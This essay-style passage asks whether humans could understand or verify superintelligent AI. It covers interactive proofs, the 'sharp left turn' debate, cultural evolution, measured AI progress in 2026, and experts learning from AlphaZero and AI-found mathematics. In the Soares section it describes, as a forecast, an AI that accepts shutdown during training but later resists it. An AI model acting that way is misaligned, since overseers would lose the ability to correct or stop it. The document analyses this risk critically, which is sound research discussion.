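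A weaker creature's predictions about a stronger one can work for a very long time and then fail completely when the stronger one does something new. When people began spraying DDT on walls in the 1940s, houseflies could still dodge a hand, but nothing in their behaviour prepared them for a surface that seemed harmless and killed insects that rested on it. Resistant populations appeared within a few years, but only because some flies happened to carry protective genes and the others died.

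Hanson liked Finney's analysis but was more disturbed by another part of the comparison, that people usually kill ants when they can. He thought we do this because it is hard to tell ants what we want. He wrote that we would love ants if we could offer them a cup of syrup for clearing the dust from a chalked area. People can understand an offer like that, so he thought superhuman minds would find us useless only if we couldn't do the work, or if somebody else could do it more cheaply. This is less reassuring if a machine can build cheaper workers. Still, language gives us a protection that the flies lacked, since somebody who knew about the poison could warn us.

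### Twelve bounces

Some forecasts are impossible for any mind, however intelligent. Heninger (2023) gives an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts. He imagines a ball bouncing, without losing speed, among three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. The disks sit at the corners of a triangle. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm.

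Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles and bounce off in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disk they are further apart. If the distance between the paths was db, the two points of impact differ by an angle of at least db/R. A bounce doubles the difference in angle, so after crossing the gap the paths are at least

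(2L/R) × db

apart. With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so any error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the middle of one might miss it. Better instruments can't remove the problem, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain.

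They don't help much before that point either. If a camera measured the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre, we could predict its path for about three bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine bounces.

We can therefore predict, without understanding a superintelligence, that it won't be able to say where the ball will be after twenty bounces. But it might still be very good at pinball. Heninger notes that professional players avoid the disks where they can. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that people can sometimes control a chaotic system they couldn't otherwise predict. A double pendulum, for example, normally swings wildly, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. AI Impacts also points out that the statistics of a chaotic motion may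 remain predictable even when its exact course is not.

### How to catch a stronger mind in a false claim

A government advised by a superintelligence needs to know whether the advice is right, which is a different problem from predicting what the machine will do next. In the 1980s computer scientists studied a simple version of this problem and developed interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a very small chance of convincing it of a false one.

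Suppose the prover claims that two networks, A and B, are different. Each consists of numbered points with lines between some of them, and they count as the same if renumbering the points of one would turn it into the other. With 50 points there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to renumber them, so the verifier can't try them all. She can do this instead:

1. She tosses a coin in secret and picks A for heads or B for tails.
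2. She renumbers the points of that network at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to tell her which network she started with.
4. She repeats the test with new coin tosses, and rejects the claim if the prover ever gets it wrong.

If the networks are different, the scrambled copy matches only one of them, and a powerful prover can find out which. If they are the same, the copy could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Greater intelligence wouldn't improve that chance, because nothing in the scrambled network depends on how the coin fell.

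By the end, the verifier can be almost certain that the networks differ without having any idea how. Similarly, someone can trust an AI-written mathematical proof without understanding it, because a simple program has checked every line.

In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that a verifier can use an interactive proof to settle in a reasonable time exactly the questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. This result is known as IP = PSPACE, and "reasonable" means that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. These questions include whether a player can force a win within a set number of moves in many board games, even on very large boards. A prover could convince a beginner that White has a forced win even if the beginner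 could not follow the strategy.

The method turns the question into a claim about an enormous sum, which the prover has to break down into claims about smaller sums. These claims concern polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ + 2x. Two different polynomials with no power higher than x³ can agree for at most three values of x. So if the prover gives a false polynomial and the verifier picks x at random from a million numbers, the polynomial will almost certainly give the wrong value for that x, and the prover will have to make another false claim about a smaller sum. Eventually the sum is small enough for the verifier to calculate herself, and she catches the false claim.

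The theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, which no real machine has, so a superintelligence might know that something was true but be unable to supply such a proof. The test with the networks also depends on keeping the coin toss secret. A machine that could watch the toss through a camera would pass every round. As with tic-tac-toe, the guarantee applies only to the game as formally defined.

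### Questions that nobody can state exactly

An interactive proof needs a question precise enough to have a definite answer. Suppose a city asks a machine where to build a hospital. If the city supplies a map and a table of travel times, "Which site gives the shortest average ambulance journey?" is precise, and the city could check the answer. "Which site is fairest?" is too vague, so the councillors could replace it with "Which site makes the longest journey as short as possible?", and the machine might prove that it had found the best site by that rule. But choosing that site might add ten minutes to the journeys of a hundred thousand people to save one remote farm a minute, and the proof wouldn't show whether that was fair.

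The travel times also have to be right. A proof can show what follows from a description of the world, but somebody has to check the description by looking. People can test some advice by trying it, as the medieval householder could with the air conditioner. Trying it is much less useful if the harm would take thirty years to appear or if nobody could undo it.

Proofs sometimes help with questions of value, because they can show that principles conflict. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof about methods of combining voters' rankings of three or more options into a single ranking. He listed a few conditions that each sound reasonable. One was that if everybody prefers one option to another, the final ranking should place the preferred option higher. He proved that no method can meet all the conditions. Anyone with some patience can check his proof, but it doesn't show which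 condition to give up.

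## How far the ape comparison applies to machines

People will only need ways to check what they can't understand if machines become hard to understand. According to step 3 of the argument from animals, machines will, because a break like the one between apes and people would separate us from more capable minds. The best-known case for this second break comes from people who worry about controlling AI, and it is mostly about what machines will be able to do, much less about whether we could follow their thinking.

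### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, predicted a "sharp left turn". He expects that some team will eventually train a system that works well in situations far outside its training. It would master physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising its most impressive feats. He points out that people reached the moon without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

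He cites our own history as evidence that the change would be sudden. Natural selection worked continuously on our ancestors, yet the best performance of any animal on several measures rose sharply once our species appeared. With machines, people now fly faster and higher than any bird and carry far more cargo.

Soares also argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a simple structure, just as the same arithmetic works for anyone counting apples. He compares general competence to a well that a system slides into once it gets close enough, but thinks nothing similar pulls the system towards the aims its developers intended. If they train it in video games to let certain characters switch it off, it might always do so during training. Once it becomes generally competent, Soares expects it to keep what it learned about judging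 situations accurately but start resisting shutdown. Human evolution followed a similar pattern. Natural selection gave apes hunger and sexual desire, which led them to leave descendants, but when those descendants became clever enough to think about reproduction, they invented condoms.

Soares means intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which people have and chimpanzees don't. He doesn't mean an AI that rewrites itself, though he thinks that could happen too. This makes his forecast weaker support for step 3 than it first appears, because a machine that gained what chimpanzees lack would be on our side of the break. Soares would add that people are still near the top of the well, and that a machine could slide much further down. But if the well consists of simple lessons that apply everywhere, the machine's science should be a better version of ours. He expects the goal to vary instead,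 and a disastrous goal can still be as easy to understand as Bostrom's park benches.

The forecast is also hard to test. Soares concedes that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because he expects little further warning. A system that got better at answering moral questions wouldn't reassure him. He says he might change his mind if machines passed certain levels of ability without a turn, but he can't say in advance what those levels are.

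### What natural selection was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, had already argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that the comparison with apes is misleading. A chimpanzee's success depends on things like finding food and dealing with rivals, and hardly at all on making technology. Selection had therefore done little to improve chimpanzees' talent for technology, so a fairly simple change could improve it enormously. Christiano thought people are also better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for, but by a much smaller margin.

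Racehorses show the same pattern. Breeders have selected them for speed for centuries, so nobody expects next year's foals to be twice as fast. If they started breeding horses to dive, they might make quick progress for a while. Developers have likewise wanted useful AI from the beginning, so Christiano expected its usefulness to improve fairly smoothly.

One reply is that developers don't train directly for most of the abilities they want. They first train a large model to predict text, and many of its abilities come as by-products. A model's talent for mathematics is a by-product in the same way as our talent for rocketry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear as prediction improved. But developers then test the model and build on what they find, which natural selection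 could not do, so Christiano's argument still works for abilities that somebody is looking for.

His reasoning is less reassuring about whether people will understand these systems. If selection makes progress smooth only in the quality selected for, other qualities may change abruptly. Developers select only partly for systems that people can understand. Customers like clear explanations, but they will also pay for a medicine that works when nobody can say why. A system could become steadily more useful while the share of its thinking that people can follow drops suddenly.

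### Learning that dies with the learner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope gives a different explanation of why human abilities grew so quickly. He begins with an animal that learns throughout its life but passes only its genes to the next generation, so what it learned is lost when it dies. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one animal's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection makes a single small change to the species.

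People found a way to pass on some of that learning. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. He thinks human brains had been improving smoothly, and that progress sped up sharply when people overcame this one obstacle.

AI developers don't face the same obstacle, because they put most of their computing power into the learning itself. They don't let a system learn for a lifetime, then delete it and keep only a slight change to its design. They usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that this wastes little because each model uses so much more computing than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest one, so saving all that work would not cause an explosion.

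Pope concludes that once we know why the human leap happened and that its cause is absent in AI, we should stop using evolution to forecast AI at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, since the mechanism is never exactly the same. That objection is fair, but the human leap is only one case, and if Pope is right about its cause, it should count for much less as evidence about AI.

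Pope may be wrong about why humans advanced so far beyond other animals. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), Jan Kulveit argues that Pope's central claim about animals, that what they learn dies with them, is misleading. Even bumblebees learn techniques from one another, so some of what an animal learns does outlive it. Since humans did not invent passing on knowledge, Pope still has to explain why it led to so much more in our case. Perhaps our ancestors passed on enough for improvements to outpace losses, as in Henrich's model, or perhaps they could combine old techniques in new ways. Until we know which, it is hard to be sure that AI has already been through the same change.

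Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies brains and AI safety, argues in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that Pope describes only one of the three things that progress requires: producing and sharing ideas, picking out the good ones, and building on them. He gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, even though no new information had reached them, because they have a sense of whether an idea is coherent, and that sense improves with use.

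When he wrote the review, Byrnes thought that publicly available AI models had hardly any of this ability to select and accumulate. A person who notices a mistaken belief can drop it for good, but a chatbot that corrects one mostly loses the correction when the conversation ends. He suspected that his examples might soon be out of date, and some are. For example, he wrote that AI had not proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself, but it has since settled several famous open problems.

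His point about lost corrections still holds, and it weakens Pope's case. A popular model takes part in millions of conversations a day and works out something useful in some of them. Unless somebody saves the result or trains a later model on it, the lesson is lost, much like what Pope's animals learn. Developers already recover some of these lessons, and nobody knows how much the rest are worth. But a system that kept all the good ones might improve faster than Pope's comparison of training runs suggests. Byrnes himself expected the change to be more gradual than a single training run, and guessed it might take a couple of years.

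### What surprised Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he replaces it with a story in which a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to leave descendants, and gives them a powerful ability to learn along with drives such as hunger and a liking for sweet food. She tests her design in Africa, finds that it works, and goes away until 2025.

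On her return she finds ice cream, video games, contraceptives and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter. People had kept inventing things, which gave them choices that didn't exist when she ran her tests, though nobody had altered her design. Byrnes expects AI developers to be surprised in the same way by machines that can invent new options for themselves.

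Ev's surprise shows that she couldn't predict what she finds, but it doesn't follow that she can't understand it. She gave people a taste for sugar, so ice cream should quickly make sense to her, and she could probably work out why somebody who dislikes being hungry would take a pill for it. Astrology might take longer to explain. The story is a good reason to expect machines to have aims their makers didn't foresee, but the makers might understand those aims quite well once they saw them.

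Some of Soares's opponents think even the surprises will be limited. Beren Millidge argues, in an essay Byrnes discusses, that it is usually easier to know what people want than how to bring it about. Byrnes gives the example that he is against a super-plague even though he has no idea how to make one. A machine that had learned human preferences could apply them to inventions no human had thought of. If Millidge is right, a machine's methods might become very hard to follow while its aims remained ordinary. Byrnes doubts that the preferences would survive so many new ideas and options, especially if nobody supervised the machine as it changed.

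### Steps that can happen only once

Vinding argues that machines will not differ from people as fundamentally as people differ from chimpanzees. Like Hanson, he thinks the important difference is that people can think abstractly at all. People have a symbolic language in which to build up a science, and technology that improves from one generation to the next. Chimpanzees have neither. Going from none to some can happen only once, so machines can only improve on what people already have. For example, we can already predict where the planets will be, so a better physics can only make those predictions slightly more accurate.

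But every first step can happen only once, and that doesn't rule out later first steps of other kinds. An observer of the first animals with nerves could have correctly called this a step from zero to one, and language would still have come later. Vinding needs to show that there is no other capacity we lack entirely, and a list of the capacities we have can't show that. Apes weren't quite at zero either, since Kanzi learned symbols and chimpanzees pass on techniques. If contract law is beyond apes because we have much more of something they have a little of, then a mind with much more of something we have might understand things that are beyond us.

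Vinding quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who says he could already calculate the maximum speed of a computer that uses all the energy of a star, and how long its messages to other stars would take. No chimpanzee could work out anything like that about us. But Naam could infer almost nothing about the computer's concepts or aims from these limits.

Vinding also uses chess ratings to question the common view that all people are close together on a scale of intelligence and machines will be far above them. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Estimates put the best possible player at around 3,600, so Carlsen's peak is about 700 points below perfect play and nearly 2,600 points above the beginner. Computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times as much computing power, to go from beating novices to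 beating Kasparov.

That ceiling now looks less certain. By 2025 the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which volunteers compile from games between programs, put Stockfish slightly above 3,600. Programs rarely play rated games against people, so these ratings may not be comparable with human ones. The estimated ceiling could be roughly right or several hundred points too low. Even a generous correction would leave the beginner further from Carlsen than Carlsen is from the best program, so Vinding's point about chess holds.

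He admits that chess doesn't represent every kind of task. Perfect players would also probably draw, which limits how far ahead anyone can get, and no such limit is obvious in biology or politics. A more basic problem is that ratings measure who wins, not how well players understand each other. Carlsen could explain many of his moves to somebody rated 1,500 points below him, while two players with equal ratings might find each other's style baffling.

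### Explorers who could not feed themselves

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) attacks the comparison with apes by asking how much of our success comes from being clever. He describes two British ships that became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic in 1846. The crews were experienced and well equipped, and the Netsilik Inuit thought of the island as rich in food, but every member of the expedition died. About fifty years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived because the Netsilik taught him how.

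Levy concludes that culture, rather than individual intelligence, explains how people spread over the world. No one person could invent all the clothes, shelters and hunting methods needed to live in the Arctic. He thinks we imagine that a cleverer machine would easily outdo us because we wrongly believe that we outdid other animals by being cleverer.

He goes too far when he writes that human problem-solving, without culture, is not very much more impressive than a gorilla's. A gorilla raised among the Netsilik would not learn to sew a parka. Culture explains why Amundsen lived and the British crews died, but we also need to explain why both had minds that could learn from the Netsilik.

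Levy anticipated the obvious objection that machines can acquire our culture, since so much of it is written down. He answered that the world keeps changing, so machines would need to go on adding to what they had read. He also accepted that they could develop a culture of their own, which might improve faster than ours.

If so, a gap between machines and people might be more like the one between the British crews and the Netsilik than the one between apes and people. Amundsen closed the gap with the Netsilik in two winters. Whether we could do as well with machines would depend on what their culture was like.

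### What copying would do to a culture

Henrich's model gives a rough idea of how fast such a culture might grow. The model has a threshold only because the typical pupil falls short of the best performer, by an amount α. A machine can give another machine a skill by copying a file, which loses nothing. That makes α zero, and with β for how much the results vary, the average change in each generation becomes

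β(0.577 + ln N)

This is positive for a group of any size, so the threshold disappears. With β = 1, a million machines would gain about 14.4 units of skill per generation. Human pupils with α = 7 would need a group of about 1.1 billion to gain as much.

Speed would multiply the effect. If a machine generation lasted a day, about 9,000 would fit into one human generation of 25 years. Speed would help most with skills that machines can practise by computing, such as programming or mathematics. It would help less with a trial of whether a drug causes harm after thirty years, because the trial takes thirty years no matter who runs it.

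The calculation also assumes that the million machines try different things. Copies of one model tend to have the same habits and make the same mistakes, so a million of them might discover little more than a few would. Levy similarly argues that a community with many opinions examines every theory thoroughly, because people are good at finding faults in theories they dislike. He hoped that machines would keep us around and flourishing for the sake of our different opinions. This seems optimistic, because machines might simulate the variety they need, as Levy allows, and could also get some of it from systems that rival companies had trained on different data.

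Copying could affect understanding as well as speed. Every human child starts with no knowledge of the culture, so a technique survives only if somebody can learn it in part of a lifetime. People have unintentionally filtered their culture this way for thousands of generations. Machines that copy skills directly don't have to make them learnable. After many rounds of copying and improvement, they might have skills that no machine has ever put into words, because none has needed to teach them.

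That would be a real obstacle for a modern Amundsen even if machines had the same kind of mind as people. People could reduce it by requiring machines to use writing that people can read when they pass on what they learn. This would slow the machines down, so developers in a race would be tempted to drop the rule.

If one machine remembered everything that every other machine had learned, it might notice connections that no human specialist knows enough to see. People could still check many of those connections one at a time.

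### A break that somebody measured

A recent case shows what a measured break in AI progress looks like. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, in this case OpenAI's own code. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower value means better prediction.

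GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, the same as a model that gave every correct token a probability of 37 per cent. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a score of about 0.76, equivalent to 47 per cent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.15 would take nearly seven years at the old pace but less than a year at the new one.

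This counts as a discontinuity here because it has a stated measure, a stated period and an earlier trend. It is a change of slope rather than a jump. The evidence that the slope changed suddenly is also limited, because two straight lines fit a smoothly bending curve fairly well, as with Kremer's population figures, and there are only 13 models.

The cause may be ordinary. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that two years of human research then produced results all at once. Toby Ord, a philosopher, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports this view in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but doubts it.

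The break appears elsewhere on other measures. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that log-perplexity leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. The Chinese news site IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of general capability, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

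| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but is less capable than two of them. Somebody who tracked only log-perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models such as o1 and o3, which work through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

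Pope had said that AI progress might still take off if AI contributed to AI research. METR has found signs of this at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks research done by AI probably caused most of the increase. nostalgebraist isn't convinced, and points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI systems were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic may only have had the same benefit from reasoning models a year later. If METR is right, machines have begun a feedback loop that apes never had, and we can learn little about where it will lead by comparing them with apes.

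None of these measures tests whether people can follow what the models are thinking. A model might predict code better because it has learned which variable names programmers like, or because it has formed a concept that no programmer has. Its log-perplexity would fall in both cases. To find a break in understanding, researchers would have to measure understanding, for instance by giving specialists a month to study a model's correct results and recording how many of the results they could explain and apply to new cases. A sudden fall in that number from one model to the next would be evidence for step 3.

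### Power without mystery, and mystery without a break

People can understand a technology even when it is suddenly far more powerful than what came before. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima released more than a thousand times as much energy as the largest conventional bomb of the war. Six days after the bombing, the American government published a general account of the science behind it, and physicists outside the project could follow it. An AI that suddenly became able to cure most diseases might use biology that doctors could learn. So Soares could be right about the sharp left turn even if step 4, the claim that we could not grasp the machines' outlook, is wrong.

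Understanding can also be lost gradually. As Latin developed into French, parents and children always understood each other, but an ancient Roman could not follow a conversation in Paris today. Machines could become incomprehensible to us in the same way, with each model only slightly harder to understand than the last. Step 4 could then come true even if the objections to a second break are sound. A gradual change could also be fast. Christiano called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubled over four years before it first doubled in a single year, and four years is not long to learn a new science.

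The intermediates between apes and people are all dead, but developers can keep their old AI models. Each model might explain its successor's outlook to its predecessor, until the explanation reached us. How much of the meaning survived would depend on how accurately each model passed it on. If every link kept 99 per cent, about 82 per cent would survive twenty links, but at 95 per cent only about 36 per cent would. People could test such a chain by using it to pass along an explanation of something they already understood.

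## What people have learned from AI systems so far

People already have some practice learning from machines that outperform them. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for more than twenty years, and in 2026 AI systems settled mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. In both fields, experts have tried to understand what the machines found.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

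AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. It has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that explores how the game might continue. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the network for chess ideas that were new to people and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

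When AlphaZero considers a position, thousands of numbers inside the network take particular values. The researchers picked positions where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another. They then looked for a weighted sum of a few of these numbers that was at least as high at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the rejected one. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the numbers for the two lines and v is the list of weights, the condition is

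v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

A sum that meets this condition may track a goal of AlphaZero's play, such as more room for its pieces. The researchers treated each such list of weights as a possible concept.

The researchers filtered the candidate concepts in two ways. First, they tried to teach each one to a weaker version of AlphaZero, saved earlier in its training. In the relevant positions, this version chose the same move as the finished program less than a fifth of the time. A concept passed if training on some examples helped the weaker version with new ones. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because they could describe those concepts just as well using patterns from grandmasters' games, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

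Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then saw how AlphaZero would have continued, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's.

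| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16 better than 7 out of 15.) Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for whole-number scores with this spread. With an error that large, the gain would still be fairly unlikely to come from chance alone, but its size would be much less certain.

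The study also had no control group of players. The researchers ran a comparison for the weaker AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of a concept. A similar comparison for people would have had some grandmasters study random AlphaZero positions before the second test. Without that, we can't tell how much the players learned about particular concepts and how much they got used to looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but think it less of a worry with players who look for unobvious moves all the time.

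In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, let Black attack it with a pawn and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king, so the extra move was not wasted. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, White would have been losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

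The researchers could explain this plan move by move, but they struggled to describe what it had in common with the other puzzles for the same concept. AlphaZero doesn't produce language, so it can't provide a description either. The players may therefore have learned an idea that nobody has put into words, much as someone can learn to hear that a chord is wrong without knowing any music theory. If they can use the idea in new positions, they have at least partial conceptual access.

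The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers looked only for concepts that take the form of a simple weighted sum, and kept only those that an AI student could learn from examples. A discarded concept may have been worthless or just hard to teach. The pupils were also unusual, ranking in the top 0.004 per cent of rated players.

### A formula that looked like a miracle

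Mathematicians got a similar chance in July 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. According to the conjecture, if every point has a small region around it in which the map never sends two points to the same place, then the map never sends any two points to the same place, and another polynomial map can undo it.

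Fable's map sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates, where u stands for 1 + xy:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, for example, the last coordinate of the result is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0. To check that the map behaves well in small regions, one calculates its Jacobian determinant, which has to be the same non-zero number everywhere and is −2.

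The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that its formula looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant could have contained 1,329 nonconstant terms, and all of them cancel, even though the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* collects some early reactions. *Fortune* wrote of AI reaching places "where the human mind can't follow". The mathematician Andrew Blumberg thought the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", because there are many polynomials and machines can check more of them than people. Tao's post, which appeared the day after the announcement, suggests that both claims were too strong. He thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find such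 a map. He also gave an explanation that other mathematicians could follow, building on a geometric account someone else had already posted.

His explanation starts with multiplying polynomials. Suppose someone multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one and gets (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). From the product alone, nobody can tell whether the linear one was t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3, so three different starting pairs lead to the same result. But anyone who already knows that it was close to t − 2 can work out exactly which pair it was, because the other two possibilities are nowhere near. So multiplication can be undone locally but not overall, which is what a counterexample needs. (Tao adds a condition that fixes the scale of the two polynomials and stops them from sharing a root.)

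The pairs of polynomials still form a space with too many dimensions. Tao reduces it to three dimensions, and then has to show that the result is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. There are three essentially different ways to do the last step of the reduction, and only one works. Tao could confirm this by calculation, but he wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

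Within a day, then, an apparent miracle with 1,329 cancellations had been reduced to a simple idea and one odd coincidence. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which terms appear in the formula but leaves the coefficients as an open problem, although Tao's construction produces those too. How mysterious a machine's result looks can depend a good deal on who has studied it. Tao is one of the best mathematicians alive, and he used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of his calculations.

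### Understanding the answer but not how the machine found it

It is less clear whether anyone understands how Fable came up with the map. Fable may have started from multiplying polynomials, as Tao did, or taken a quite different route. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo raised this problem after AI refuted one of his hypotheses in October 2026.

He and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the exponential time hypothesis about 25 years earlier. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which you choose "true" or "false" for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth, but models at OpenAI and Anthropic found methods that do.

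Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP that he would have much preferred the discovery to come from "a human who could explain their thought process" (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*). In his view, the reasoning behind a solution is often worth more than the solution, because other people can apply that reasoning to new problems.

Human mathematicians don't always share how they found their proofs. Carl Friedrich Gauss removed most traces of how he had found his, but readers still learned from them. Machines may leave better records. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and asked for all its raw data, which the company agreed to publish. Such records would help most if the model's written reasoning matched whatever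 led it to the answer, but it might not.

Lance Fortnow, another computer scientist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs of the result within days. Simplifying a proof is better evidence of understanding than checking it successfully, because it is hard to shorten a proof without knowing which parts matter.

Something similar happened in November with the minimum spanning tree problem, the task of finding the cheapest set of cables that connects a number of towns. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, which researchers had sought for decades. In their paper, which Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed on his blog, they wrote that AI had produced all the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. Aaronson thinks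 using AI in such work is now standard, so people may often have its help with the simplifying too.

In these cases, people did not find the ideas, but they could learn them and improve on the AI's presentation of them. Impagliazzo doubted that even this role would last. He expected AI to do most of the solving, which would leave people to verify and explain "until next year".

People may run out of time to study what AI systems produce before they reach the limits of what they can understand. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on a single day in October 2026, according to Enter.co. If each took one specialist a week to digest, the full set would take nearly 14 years of work. The world has enough mathematicians to share that work, but in many subjects only a handful of people could read a new paper closely, and they would need to finish before the next batch arrived.

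### Two weeks with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The hardest test so far began on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that certain zeros of a function he had defined all lie on one line. If they do, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. Two groups of specialists confirmed the proof the next day.

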